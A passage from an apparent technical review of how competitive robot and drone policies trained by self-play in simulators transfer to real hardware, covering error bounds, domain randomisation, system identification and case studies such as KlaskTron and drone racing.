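The lemma also needs an error limit that holds in every state, including states that nobody has recorded. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version for learned simulators that measures the error only on the recorded data, but adds a term for how far the new policy's behaviour departs from that of the policy that collected the data. Self-play keeps changing both sides' behaviour, so this term will tend to grow during training. The survey also notes that some methods run a policy inside a learned model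 for fewer than 10 steps at a time because errors compound. At 50 decisions a second, 10 steps last a fifth of a second, which is enough for a policy to learn a quick dodge but too short for most of a fight.

### A glitch in a small game

A constructed game shows what happens when one entry in a payoff table is badly wrong. The attacker can attack from the flank, attack from the front, or use a glitch in the physics, and the defender can guard its side or its front. Each entry is the attacker's win rate, and whatever the attacker wins, the defender loses.

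| Attack | Against side guard | Against front guard | Real win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.6 | 0.4 | Same as simulated |
| Frontal | 0.4 | 0.6 | Same as simulated |
| Glitch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 against both |

(The flank attack does better against the side guard because, in this game, that guard turns too slowly to follow it.)

In the simulator, the glitch wins more often than either other attack whatever the defender does, so at equilibrium the attacker uses nothing else. On hardware, it wins one bout in ten. The largest error in the table is $e = 0.8$, which makes the bound $2e = 1.6$. A win rate cannot change by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out, even though four of the six cells have no error. The attacker's actual loss is also large, since switching to a sound attack could raise its win rate by 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the defence.

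The glitch also affects the defender, which never uses it. Both guards lose 90% of bouts against the glitch, so the defender gets the same reward whichever it chooses, and every mixture of the two is part of some simulated equilibrium. Training therefore gives the defender no reason to prefer one guard or to learn when to switch, which leaves it unprepared for real attacks. If it settles on the side guard, a real attacker who goes round the flank will win 60% of bouts, compared with 50% against an even mixture of guards. If the sound attacks were stronger, winning 80% of bouts against the wrong guard and 20% against the right one instead of 60% and 40%, the attacker's win rate could be 30 percentage points higher than against an even mixture.

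If the engineers remove the glitch, the game becomes informative again. An attacker who chooses flank or frontal at random, with equal probability, wins with probability 0.5 against either guard. Any other mixture guarantees less, because the defender can guard against the more frequent attack. The defender's best choice is also an even mixture.

This guarantee withstands small errors. If every remaining win rate is off by up to 0.05, the even mixture still wins at least 0.45 against either guard, because its win rate is an average of win rates that each fall by at most 0.05. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) includes such worst-case values among the properties of a game that change only in proportion to errors in the payoffs. The guarantee falls by $e$ because it compares the mixture with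 its own simulated result. The $2e$ bound allows for a second error because it compares the mixture with the best real alternative, whose win rate the simulator may have underestimated.

### A defence that the simulator lacks

Suppose the real defender has a third option that the simulator cannot represent, and this option limits both sound attacks to a win rate of 0.2. Every mixture of flank and frontal then wins 0.2 against it, so the attacker's guaranteed win rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This would happen even if all the simulated win rates were exactly right.

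The $2e$ bound does not prevent this because it compares two games with the same strategies. In formal terms, let $D$ be the defences in the simulator and $M$ the missing ones. The real guarantee of the attacker's trained strategy $a^*$ is

$$\min\left(\;\min_{d \in D} u(a^*,d),\;\; \min_{d \in M} u(a^*,d)\right)$$

The part for $D$ is at least the simulated guarantee minus $e$. The part for $M$ could be as low as zero, and no test inside the simulator can give a tighter bound. A missing defence lowers the guarantee only if it works better against $a^*$ than every defence in the simulator, so many omissions are harmless, but an opponent looks for the harmful ones.

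Wellman and colleagues state a related rule about regret, which they define as the most a player could gain by switching strategies. As the list of available strategies grows, the regret of a given pair of strategies can rise but never fall, because the best choice from a longer list is at least as good. In the small game, a defender facing an even mixture of attacks gains nothing by switching between the two guards, but gains 0.3 by switching to the third defence once it is available.

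A defence that the simulator leaves out reduces what the attacker can guarantee. The attacker loses nothing from having an extra attack, because it need not use it, but that attack may reduce what the defender can guarantee. A side that wants to know how safe its policy is should therefore worry most about the opponent's options that the simulator leaves out.

Self-play can miss a strategy for two reasons. Some strategies are possible in the simulator but never came up in training, and longer training or a more varied league may add these. Others need something the simulator doesn't contain. If it has no smoke, no amount of self-play will produce a smoke screen until someone thinks to add smoke to the simulator.

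Adding the third defence to the simulator would correct the attacker's expectation of winning half its bouts. It would not help the attacker win this game, since neither of its sound attacks beats that defence. But the corrected expectation could matter more than any improvement in tactics if the attacker uses it to decide whether to attack at all.

### What a strategy depends on

The table of win rates defines each kind of exploit precisely. A simulator artefact has a cell where the real win rate is much lower than the simulated one, while a transferable tactic has roughly the same win rates in both settings. An opponent-specific exploit may also have accurate simulated win rates, but it wins only against the strategies that training opponents happened to choose. For instance, always going round the flank wins 60% of the time against a training partner that always guards its side, but 40%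 against a real opponent that guards its front.

Nobody can fill in the real table before the fight, but it may be possible to predict which cells will change from how well engineers can measure what the strategy depends on and whether the opponent can alter it. These two factors suggest the following order, from most to least likely to survive.

| What the strategy depends on | Can engineers measure it in advance? | Can the opponent alter it? |
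|---|---|---|
| Geometry, energy and timing | Yes, accurately | Very little |
| Friction and contact | Roughly, and it varies from day to day | Somewhat |
| Sensing and delay | On their own machine, in known conditions | Yes, by hiding or interfering |
| Weapon effects | Only by destroying equipment, and rarely on the enemy's | Yes, with different protection |
| An opponent's habits | Only from past behaviour | Yes, at any time |

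Strategies based on geometry and energy should transfer best because these quantities are easy to measure and both sides obey the same physical laws. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second that dives 1,000 metres reaches about 244 metres per second if thrust balances drag, and an opponent cannot prevent this gain. Timing also belongs here when it follows from distances and speeds. However, the margin for error matters as much as the kind of strategy. A robot covering 10 metres at 5 metres per second arrives after 2 seconds, and a 2% error in its speed changes that by about 0.04 seconds. A plan with half a second to spare will survive this error, but one with 0.02 seconds to spare may not.

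Friction is harder to predict, since dust or a worn tyre can change it between bouts. Some of the error in simulated friction cancels when both robots stand on the same floor. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, both lose grip, but the heavier robot can still push harder if their tyres are alike. So a tactic that requires more grip than the opponent has should transfer better than one that requires a specific amount. Tactics that depend on the exact angle of a collision should transfer worst in this class, because small errors grow quickly in collisions.

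Sensing comes next, though its rank is debatable. An engineer can measure a constant delay in a robot's own motors and cameras more easily than the friction of an unfamiliar floor. But the quality of the sensor data also depends partly on the opponent, which is a harder problem. An opponent that has an unusual shape or attacks with the sun behind it can produce sensor data unlike the policy's training data, even without contact. A strategy that requires only the opponent's approximate position should survive this better than one that reacts to small movements.

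Weapon effects are hard to simulate because damage depends on details such as where a blow lands and how the material behind it breaks. Tests are expensive, and the enemy's equipment may not be available to test on. Damage is also often permanent, which brings it close to the worst case of the simulation lemma. A simulator may therefore replace damage with a rule, such as counting any shot from a certain position as a kill, and a policy trained in it learns to satisfy that rule. If a contest on real hardware scores hits the same way, the policy can do well there whether or not the weapon would have worked.

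Strategies that depend on an opponent's habits should be the least reliable, because an opponent who notices the pattern can change it before the next bout. Habits that come from a physical limit are an exception. A pilot who avoids very tight turns because of the strain on the body cannot simply decide to stop avoiding them, so a strategy that exploits this depends on something closer to the top of the table.

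Most strategies depend on several of these at once. A flank attack needs enough speed to get around the opponent, enough grip to turn, a sensor that keeps the opponent in view, and a weapon that does damage from the side. The attack should be only as reliable as the weakest of these.

This order is a hypothesis that evidence from competing robots and AI-flown aircraft could contradict. If it is right, tactics based on position and energy should look much the same in the simulator and on hardware, while those based on contact and sensing should fail more often. A tactic that depends on wrong physics should fail from the first real bout, whereas one that exploits an opponent's habit may win until the opponent adapts. The order could also be wrong because engineers know that contact is hard to simulate and put a lot of effort into it, so contact tactics may transfer better than sensing tactics,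 or even as well as those based on geometry.

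## Methods that remove false exploits before transfer

Engineers have five main ways to stop a policy from relying on a simulator's errors. They can vary the physics at random, train against the physics that lowers the policy's performance most, measure the real machine to correct the simulator, run the policy in a second simulator, or alternate simulation with hardware trials. All five address only physics, so exploits that work only against particular opponents still have to be removed through league play.

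### Domain randomisation

The idea behind domain randomisation goes back to experiments with evolved robot controllers in the 1990s. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, divided a simulator into two parts. The base set holds the interactions the designer has deliberately modelled, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The implementation aspects are whatever else the program needs to run, and have no basis in reality. A controller should transfer if it relies only on the base set and tolerates small errors in it. To get such controllers, Jakobi varied the base set slightly from trial to trial and varied the implementation aspects so much that no controller could score reliably by using them.

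The simulation has to vary from one trial to the next. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added the same extra noise to every trial, and evolution produced controllers that used the noise and failed on the real robot.

One test of the method used a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at the junction. The simulator contained no junction, so when the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second one. Sensor readings near the missing junction varied at random between trials, so a reliable controller had to ignore them. The simulator took only about 300 lines of code, yet Jakobi reports that controllers that were reliable in it behaved very robustly in the real maze.

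Modern domain randomisation draws new values for parameters such as friction, mass and motor strength from chosen ranges in every training bout. Because training maximises the average reward, an exploit that needs a particular value will remain unless that value is rare enough.

How rare it has to be depends on what the exploit gains and costs. Suppose that sound fighting wins half of all bouts in every simulated world. A glitch raises the win rate by 0.4 in worlds where it works and lowers it by 0.3 where it fails. If it works in a share $p$ of the worlds, then always using it changes the average win rate by

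$$0.4p - 0.3(1-p) = 0.7p - 0.3$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 3/7. A policy that cannot tell the worlds apart therefore keeps the glitch if it works in more than about 43% of them, and then loses 0.3 on a real machine.

The same calculation can also lead training to drop a sound tactic. Suppose a charge needs good grip, has the same gains and losses as the glitch, and works on the real floor. If only 40% of the simulated floors have enough grip, training drops it. This is one reason wider ranges are not always better. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that ranges that are too broad can make a policy over-cautious and may still not include the real system. *Phys2Real* (2025) similarly notes that randomised policies often settle on averaged behaviour that sacrifices performance for robustness.

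The calculation changes if the policy has a memory. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on transfer for groups of robots, describes policies that use the recent history of a run to infer hidden physical properties. Such a policy can learn to try the glitch briefly and continue only if it works. If the trial lowers the win rate by 0.05, the average change in win rate is $0.4p - 0.05$.

| Share of worlds where the glitch works | Always use it | Test it first | Best choice in training |
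|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.23 | −0.01 | Never use it |
| 30% | −0.09 | +0.07 | Test it first |
| 50% | +0.05 | +0.15 | Test it first |
| 70% | +0.19 | +0.23 | Test it first |
| 90% | +0.33 | +0.31 | Always use it |

With memory, the policy now keeps the glitch whenever the glitch works in more than 12.5% of the simulated worlds. The damage on hardware is usually smaller, because the test fails and the policy returns to sound fighting after losing 0.05 instead of 0.3. But the real machine may respond to the test in a way that resembles neither kind of simulated world, and the policy may then continue with the glitch as if it had worked.

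Randomising parameters also cannot correct an omission that all the simulated worlds share, such as battery drain. If an engineer draws a different motor strength for every bout, the policy will learn to fight with weak motors. But within a bout the strength stays the same however hard the robot attacks, so training never rewards saving energy. An engineer has to notice the omission and add battery drain to the simulator, and can then randomise its rate like any other parameter. Jakobi had already found that identifying the implementation aspects was the hardest part of the method.

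### Worst-case training

Plain averaging tolerates a glitch that fails now and then. Worst-case training, also called adversarial training, looks instead for

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\; J(\theta, \xi)$$

where $J(\theta,\xi)$ is again the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in world $\xi$, and $\Xi$ is the set of allowed worlds. In practice, a second learner can play the part of the minimum. It picks the physics, or pushes the robot at awkward moments, and its reward rises as the policy's falls.

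In the example above, the glitch disappears if it fails in even one allowed world, because the worst case is then 0.3 below sound fighting. Unfortunately, the charge also disappears if one allowed floor is slippery enough. A milder version maximises the average over the worst 10% of worlds. If the glitch fails in a share $q < 0.1$ of worlds, the worst tenth contains all the failures and some successes, so the glitch beats sound fighting only if $0.4(0.1-q) > 0.3q$, or $q$ is below about 0.057. The glitch therefore remains only if it works in more than 94% of worlds, compared with 43% under plain averaging.

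In a fight, physics that hurts one robot usually helps its opponent, so an adversary working against robot A may pick simulated worlds in which robot B's glitch works. Robot A then learns to counter a glitch that doesn't exist on hardware, much as the hiders learned to lock every box. Limiting the adversary to plausible physics should reduce this problem, but someone first has to measure real machines to find out what is plausible.

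### System identification

In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), researchers sent wave-like position commands to each joint of a robot arm and hand, recorded the joint's path, and fitted the simulated joint so that it responded nearly the same way to the same commands.

The choice of movements matters because different errors can produce the same motion. A wheeled robot that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared might weigh 10 kilograms and push with 20 newtons, or weigh 20 kilograms and push with 40. A recording of it accelerating across an open floor fits both, but in a shoving match the heavier robot would push twice as hard. Loading the robot with an extra 10 kilograms would distinguish the two, because the lighter robot would then accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the heavier one at 1.33.

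*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) presents a method for designing test movements that separate parameters in this way. The method improved both parameter estimates and policy transfer on a simulated four-legged robot, humanoid and small drone. On a real humanoid, it made the simulator match the robot's motion more closely. That is encouraging, but a better match to recorded motion need not produce a better policy, as Singh's walking policies showed.

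Measuring the real system may also be a better use of time than widening the randomisation ranges. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two on a pendulum, using a second simulated pendulum with hidden parameters in place of a real one. A few measurement runs closed most of the transfer gap. Once any such data was available, policies trained at the estimated parameters did best, and broad randomisation was no substitute even when its range included the true values. The set-up favours measurement, however, because the stand-in was itself a model with parameters to estimate, whereas a real robot may also have mechanisms that the simulator lacks.

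*World Translation* (2026) describes how randomizing a simulator's parameters gives up some of the policy's performance, while fitting them gives up the ability to model anything outside a fixed structure. For example, if the simulated gearbox has no term for backlash, no friction value will reproduce the rattle it causes. A fitted model is also static, as *Phys2Real* points out, whereas batteries drain and tyres wear during a fight. *AdaDexTrack* combined both methods, randomly varying the arm and hand parameters around their nominal values and using wider ranges for the objects the hand had to hold. A fighting robot's designers could likewise use wider ranges for an opponent they cannot measure.

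Engineers can deal with a missing term by training a neural network, called a learned actuator model, on recordings of how the motors respond. They don't have to specify the mechanism.

### KlaskTron

KLASK is a table game in which players steer pegs with magnets under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a robot version for under $2,500. Motors move the magnets, an overhead camera tracks the game, and a policy chooses new velocities 50 times a second. The policy learned in simulation by playing against its past versions, most often recent ones. The team left out the commercial game's small magnetic obstacles.

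The first attempt combined idealised motors with domain randomisation. It failed immediately on hardware because the policy commanded movements that the real motors could not produce. The paper doesn't give the number of trials.

The team then recorded the real machine following scripted circles, diagonals and sweeps, for 12.5 minutes according to the main text and 23.2 according to the appendix. A small neural network learned to predict the next velocity from the last ten time steps of commands and velocities, which is enough history to reproduce the delay between command and movement. Its typical error was 0.013 metres per second, compared with the policy's maximum command of 0.4 metres per second along each axis. With this network in the simulator and domain randomisation switched off, the policy transferred to the real machine without further training.

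The real peg's reversal time suggests why the motor model made such a difference. The peg takes 77 milliseconds to stop from 0.5 metres per second and another 111 to reach that speed in the opposite direction, so a full reversal lasts about nine of the policy's decisions. A policy trained with idealised motors may learn moves that depend on reversing much faster.

Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that precise identification is more critical for their machine than broad randomisation, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The randomised parameters listed in the appendix are friction, bounciness and the mass of the ball, with no mention of how the motors respond. Randomising the motors' delay and strength might also have worked, since that was where the simulator was wrong.

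The policy then played ten games against a recreational human player and won one. That result doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap, because no human played against the policy in the simulator, where it might also have lost. Its mistakes are better evidence of the gap, because it often chose the right direction and speed for a shot but the peg missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. A model of the motors alone doesn't include the peg's lag behind the magnet beneath it, which is about 0.4 centimetres when the peg changes direction, or the errors in the camera's position estimates.

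The robot did better in defence, averaging 7.4 blocks a game and learning to clear the ball by bouncing it off the walls. Blocking a shot doesn't require the precise contact that scoring does, because the peg only has to be in roughly the right place. This fits the expectation that tactics based on position transfer better than those based on contact, although ten games against one person aren't enough to establish it.

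### Testing in a second simulator

Testing a policy in a second physics engine takes little effort and can be done before any hardware trial. *H2-COMPACT* (2025), which studies humanoids that carry objects together with people, trained its policy in Isaac Gym and checked it in MuJoCo before moving to the physical robot. A glitch that depends on one engine's contact solver should fail in another. For example, a robot that learned to exploit the doubled impulses in Nimble would lose that advantage in an engine that applies them once.

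In the earlier example of selection among equal strategies, the best of 1,000 appeared to win 66% of its bouts but truly won 50%. Its expected win rate in a second simulator with independent errors is 50%, so the false advantage disappears. If the two simulators share half of their error variance, it is 58%, so half of the false advantage remains. The test also loses its value when engineers use it to choose between policies. If they run 100 finalists in the second simulator and keep the one that scores best, its score there averages about 63% even when the errors are independent.

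Testing an exploit in several simulators won't catch errors that all of them share. For example, no physics engine simulates dents in armour unless somebody programs the damage. Box surfing would probably also have survived a change of engine, because the designers would have carried their movement rule over to the new one.

*PolySim* (2025) trains a humanoid's policy in several simulators at once so that no single simulator's quirks dominate. When tested in MuJoCo, the resulting policy succeeded 52.8% more often than one trained only in IsaacSim. The policy also ran on a real humanoid without further training, but the 52.8% improvement was measured in simulation.

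Readers can easily mistake a comparison between simulators for a result on hardware. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small wheeled robots that carry blocks and folding ramps. In one task, a single team built a set of letters. In the other, two teams each tried to build a two-storey structure, with one block too few for both to finish. Training took place in the PyBullet simulator, where all the robots completed their actions at the same moment. Real robots take different amounts of time to turn, start or keep rolling. To reproduce these differences, the researchers built a slower and more realistic simulator in Gazebo.

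A policy that built the letters in 97% of attempts in PyBullet succeeded in only 47% in Gazebo. The researchers proposed out-of-distribution state initialisation, which adds to training some of the unfamiliar situations that differences in timing cause. They ran the trained policy in Gazebo, took 15 states from three of the runs, and used them as starting points for further training in PyBullet. They also tried domain randomisation by replacing 30% of actions with a stop.

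| Method | Building letters, in Gazebo | Two-team competition, in Gazebo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47% | 43% |
| With randomisation | 50% | 47% |
| With the new starting states | 67% | 53% |
| With both | 77% | 67% |

Zhao and colleagues report that their method improves "Sim2Real performance by 20%", but they use that term for the move from PyBullet to Gazebo, which are both simulators. They don't say which comparison the figure comes from, and two comparisons show a gain of 20 percentage points. One adds the new states to standard training in the letter task, and the other adds them to randomisation in the competition. Each success rate comes from 30 attempts, so the first gain means 20 successes instead of 14, a difference that chance could produce. The competition's success rate is the sum of both teams' win rates, so a higher rate means that more games ended with a finished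 structure and is little evidence of how well either team fought.

The method teaches a policy to recover from situations it would not otherwise have met in training. It doesn't correct the timing, since the robots in PyBullet still act in sync after each new start. A plan that depends on two robots finishing a move together can therefore still earn reward.

In PyBullet, robots learned to enter the other team's area and raise a block there to stop that team from finishing. The same behaviour appeared in Gazebo and on the physical robots, although the physical results are described without success rates. The tactic looks transferable because it depends on solid objects taking up space.

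### Alternating simulation with hardware trials

Hardware trials can expose errors that every simulator shares. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) introduces the transferability approach, an early method for using such trials sparingly. The search runs in simulation, and a few of the solutions it finds are tested on the real robot. The algorithm scores each tested solution by how closely its simulated behaviour matches its real behaviour. From these scores it learns a transferability function, which predicts how close the match will be for any other solution, given a description of that solution. The search then favours solutions with both high reward and high predicted transferability, and the robot tests a few more.

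The method works even if nobody knows what caused an error. One failed attempt at box surfing on a real floor would lower the predicted transfer of all similar behaviours, whether the fault lay in the contact solver or in the movement rule. However, the method avoids the areas where the simulator is poor instead of correcting them. If all hard collisions transfer badly, a robot will learn to fight without them, even if some would have worked. The method also misses tactics that would work in reality but fail in the simulator, because they are never selected for a trial.

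The alternative is to use the recordings from each trial to correct the simulator. Residual methods, which *World Translation* reviews, keep the simulator and add a learned correction to either its predictions or its input actions. Training in the corrected simulator then produces a new policy, which may exploit a different error, so the cycle has to repeat. In self-play, recordings from earlier bouts may also soon cover the wrong situations.

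Real trials can expose a large glitch in a few bouts, but a small one may take hundreds. If a policy that wins 90% of simulated bouts were equally successful in real ones, it would win five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 sets of ten. Ten bouts can therefore expose a glitch that lowers the win rate to 50%. Detecting a drop from 60% in simulation to 55% in reality takes about 600 bouts, for an 80% chance of noticing the drop and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Trials will usually miss small simulated advantages, such as the extra 2% of grip.

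### Detailed or abstract simulators

All of these methods leave open how detailed the simulator should be. KlaskTron is good evidence for a detailed simulator, since a more faithful motor model turned immediate failure into working play. The craft robots also support adding detail, because leaving out the timing of actions roughly halved the success rate in the letter task. But Jakobi's maze shows that a simulator can omit even the junction if the controller doesn't need it.

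*Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2025) is the most direct test of a deliberately simple simulator. Labiosa and Hanna trained pairs of robots to play football together in a program where each robot is a rectangle that moves exactly as commanded and never collides with another robot. The simulator ran 30 times as fast as a high-fidelity alternative. Existing software handled vision, walking and kicking on the real humanoids, so the policy only had to decide where to go and when to kick. *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics* (Scheper and de Croon, 2017) defines abstraction in robots in much the same way, as processed sensor data plus low-level controllers that carry out higher-level commands.

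Labiosa and Hanna then removed one feature of their training at a time and tested the policies on the real robots, ten times from each of six starting positions. Half of the positions included a stationary defender. Adding up the results gives these totals.

| Training simulator | Successes in 60 trials |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50 |
| Simulated robots move too fast | 37 |
| Simulated robots have their real size | 31 |
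| No random variation when a robot pushes the ball | 17 |

The last row describes a simulator artefact and its fix. Without random variation in the contact, the ball always left a simulated robot at a predictable speed and angle, and the policies learned to push it towards the goal instead of kicking. Pushing failed on real robots because the ball moved off unpredictably. The paper states that these policies failed nine times out of ten in both tasks, but its table shows success rates from 0 to 90% depending on the starting position. Adding the random variation removed the exploit without a better contact model.

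Policies trained with simulated robots about four times their real size did better on hardware, even though the wrong size made the simulator less realistic. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the large robots learned to keep a greater distance from others, and that too much realism can stop a team from discovering cooperation. Accuracy still mattered for walking speed, where an error reduced the number of successes by 13.

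No single level of detail is right for every simulator. A simulator can leave out a detail if the policy doesn't need it or if separate software on the robot handles it. Leaving out collisions between robots, for instance, prevents a policy from learning false collision tactics, but also real ones. That is a small loss in football against a stationary defender, but it would remove most of the contest in a shoving match.

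An opponent can also turn a harmless simplification into a harmful one. Real robots need about a second to kick, but Labiosa and Hanna removed this delay from their simulation because it made kicking hard for the policies to learn. That did little harm in trials where nobody could take the ball away, but a moving opponent would have about a second to reach it.

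## What competing robots have shown

Labiosa and Hanna's real football trials had at most a stationary defender. In several other projects, the opponent moved and had its own learned policy. Researchers trained these policies against each other in simulation, then used them without further training on real robots that raced or chased each other. Some of the learned tactics reappeared on the robots, including a few that depend on contact. The way an opponent flew caused the clearest failure.

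### Football and scale cars

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a miniature humanoid with 20 motorised joints to play one-against-one football. The policy first learned to get up and to score against an untrained opponent, then practised full games against earlier copies of itself. The real pitch measured 5 metres by 4, and a motion-capture system of fixed cameras around the room tracked both robots and the ball.

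To measure the sim-to-real gap, the team had the robot try to get up from the ground and score within 10 seconds. It scored in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch, a difference that chance could produce. The real robot walked 13% faster than the simulated one, but turned 11% more slowly and took 28% longer to get up.

The fast turn also transferred from simulation to hardware. The robot pivots on the corner of one foot and spins, a method that the researchers say would be hard to program by hand. The physical robot turned at 2.85 radians per second, about four times as fast as the scripted turn supplied for it. The transfer is surprising because the spin depends on friction over a tiny area, so it could easily have been a simulator artefact.

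Haarnoja and colleagues also tested how the policy reacted to an opponent. In simulation, when the opponent had the ball, the robot first moved between the ball and its own goal to block a shot. On the real pitch, it walked around an opponent standing in its way in all 10 trials and scored in 9 of them. The opponent stood still in both tests. The team also saw robots defend their goal in real matches, but gave no success rate.

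In *Dynamic Multi-Team Racing*, Werner, Seyde and colleagues (2023) raced one-tenth-scale cars in teams of two. A team's result depended only on its better-placed car, so one car could help by sacrificing its own position. The learned team drove 20 five-lap races with physical cars against each of two opposing teams. One had learned without the shared team training, and the other used a planner that predicts where nearby cars will go and avoids them.

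The learned team won more than 80% of races against the first and more than 70% against the second. Its cars were slightly slower than the planner's when alone on the track, averaging 6.8 seconds a lap to the planner's 6.7, but they had better racing tactics. In one race, the rear car slowed down to hold up both opponents while its teammate drove away. In another, a car pulled up behind an opponent and knocked it aside, which Werner and colleagues call a pit manoeuvre.

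The cars learned the pit manoeuvre in a simulator with a crude model of contact. When two simulated cars overlapped, a spring force pushed them apart, and the program temporarily used a less accurate model of their motion. The bump still worked on real cars, perhaps because it needs only a shove in roughly the right direction. But the paper gives only one example on real cars and no success rate. Contact was common in these races. Against the planner, cars using the learned policy averaged one collision each per race, compared with 0.25 for the planner's cars.

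Werner and colleagues also found that the learned cars were too sensitive to observed opponents. The cars sometimes swerved far off the racing line when no interaction was likely, and did so more on hardware than in simulation. A later drone race showed that this problem can be serious.

### Drones trained only to win

A racing drone usually learns from a dense reward, given continuously for progress towards the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) used a sparse reward instead. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its rival, and 50 for completing a lap first. The only other terms were penalties for sharp rotation and crashing. Two drones learned together in simulation, and the team then ran the policies on real 32-gram quadrotors.

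For comparison, the researchers trained a solo racer with the usual progress reward and a hybrid that learned against a rival but was rewarded for progress and for overtaking. In simulation, the drone trained to win beat the solo racer in all 50 races on the simpler of two tracks and in 42 of 50 on the other. It also coped with obstacles, while the solo racer could not complete a lap with them in place because its reward discouraged it from flying away from a gate to get around something.

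The drone trained to win also transferred better. On the simpler track, its average speed on hardware differed from its speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the solo racer, and it crashed less often per lap. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to competition, which may expose the policy to more difficult situations, much as worst-case training does. However, the two drones were also trained with different rewards. The team trained another drone alone with the sparse reward, which would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't give its speed gap. The hybrid also trained against a rival, and it transferred badly. Competition alone therefore doesn't ensure good transfer, and its effect is still uncertain.

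The best evidence of a tactic comes from a real race in which the leading drone defended a narrow lead. It took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. When the opponent had already crashed, the same policy flew a safer line. Pasumarti and colleagues list overtaking as another learned skill, but the real race they analyse in detail shows a block. The block relies on a physical limit, since two drones cannot use the same part of a gate at once. It may also have depended on the rival's habits, because a more cautious drone could have slowed and followed the leader through.

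### A crash caused by the opponent's poor transfer

The researchers then used real drones to race each pair of policies three times on the simpler track. The drone trained to win did better than the solo racer in their races against each other, but both finished with the same average win rate because the drone trained to win drew all three of its races against the hybrid, the weakest opponent in the group.

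The hybrid flew so differently on hardware that it made the better drone crash in all three races. The better drone had a clear lead in two of them when it crashed, and in the third it crashed at the start as both drones rushed towards the central gate. In simulation, the better drone had beaten the same opponent in 66% of races on this track. At that rate, it would fail to win any of three races only about 4% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation, although three races are very few.

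The crashes are hard to explain by the better drone's physics alone. Its policy takes in 42 numbers at each step, six of which are the opponent's relative position and velocity. Even if the simulator had modelled the better drone's motors and airframe perfectly, the opponent would still have moved in unfamiliar ways, because the hybrid's policy flew a real drone differently from a simulated one. The better drone's policy would then have received inputs unlike those in training and could have responded with a bad command.

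An error in the simulated physics of one drone can become an error in the other drone's model of its opponent. Correcting the simulated physics of both drones would remove this source of strange behaviour, but not others. The drone trained to win had never met the hybrid in training, and the team also observed collisions and erratic opponents in simulated races.

This also means that a policy in a contest has no single sim-to-real gap. The gap can be small against one opponent and large against another. The speed gap of 0.43 metres per second was a good result for the drone trained to win, but it did not predict what happened in the races against the hybrid.

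Pasumarti and colleagues suggest two remedies, more randomisation during training and adaptation during flight. The randomisation would need to cover how opponents behave, as well as their mass and motors. An opponent with a damaged propeller might cause the same trouble as the hybrid, without skill or intent to deceive.

### League play with four drones

League play is one way to vary the opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a drone for races with up to four competitors. In training, it raced past versions of itself 75% of the time and members of a fixed league of 20 policies otherwise. Four of those policies had learned to fly fast alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 came from groups of four drones that had trained together.

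Geles and colleagues used a dense reward for progress, with a bonus for rank and penalties for flying close to another drone or hitting it. These penalties directly encouraged safe behaviour, although the team describes it as arising "without explicit safety constraints". Blocking and giving way had no rewards of their own.

The simulator also included downwash, the air that a drone's propellers push downwards. At each step the program released particles beneath every rotor, with a starting speed of

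$$v = \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho A}}$$

where $T$ is the thrust, $\rho$ the density of air and $A$ the area swept by the propeller. For the team's 220-gram drone, this gives about 7 metres per second when hovering and 18 at full thrust. The particles spread out and slowed down, and any drone that flew through them felt a wind. In a simulator without this effect, flying just below a rival costs nothing, so a policy could learn to pass there and then lose height on a real track.

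The team tested the model with two drones flying in circles, one of them half a metre above the other. A lower drone trained with downwash sped up to get out of the wake and held its height. A lower drone trained without downwash drifted behind, and its height varied more when it followed the upper drone. The supplement lists 15 flights per "deployed configuration" but doesn't explicitly identify them as hardware flights.

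In simulated drone races, the choice of training partners mattered a great deal. Four copies of a drone trained to race alone had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate, because they all chose the same line. Four drones that had trained together almost never collided, since each had settled on a different line. But when one of these drones raced against copies of itself, the average share of the race completed fell to about 60%. The drones had learned to fit in with particular partners, much as a competitor can learn an exploit that works only against a particular opponent, and the failure involved no error in the simulated physics.

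In simulated races against three copies of itself, the league-trained drone completed about 90% of the race on average. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, it still completed 56%. Across fields of one to eight drones, its average crash rate was 23%, compared with 78% for solo racers. The paper's headline claim of 50% fewer collisions also comes from simulated races.

On the real track, Geles and colleagues raced the policy against copies of itself and against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. Each race was three laps through seven gates, and a drone that crashed received credit for the gates it had passed.

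| Real flights | Number | Average share completed by learned drones | Average share completed by champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying alone | 13 learned, 10 champion | 100% | 100% |
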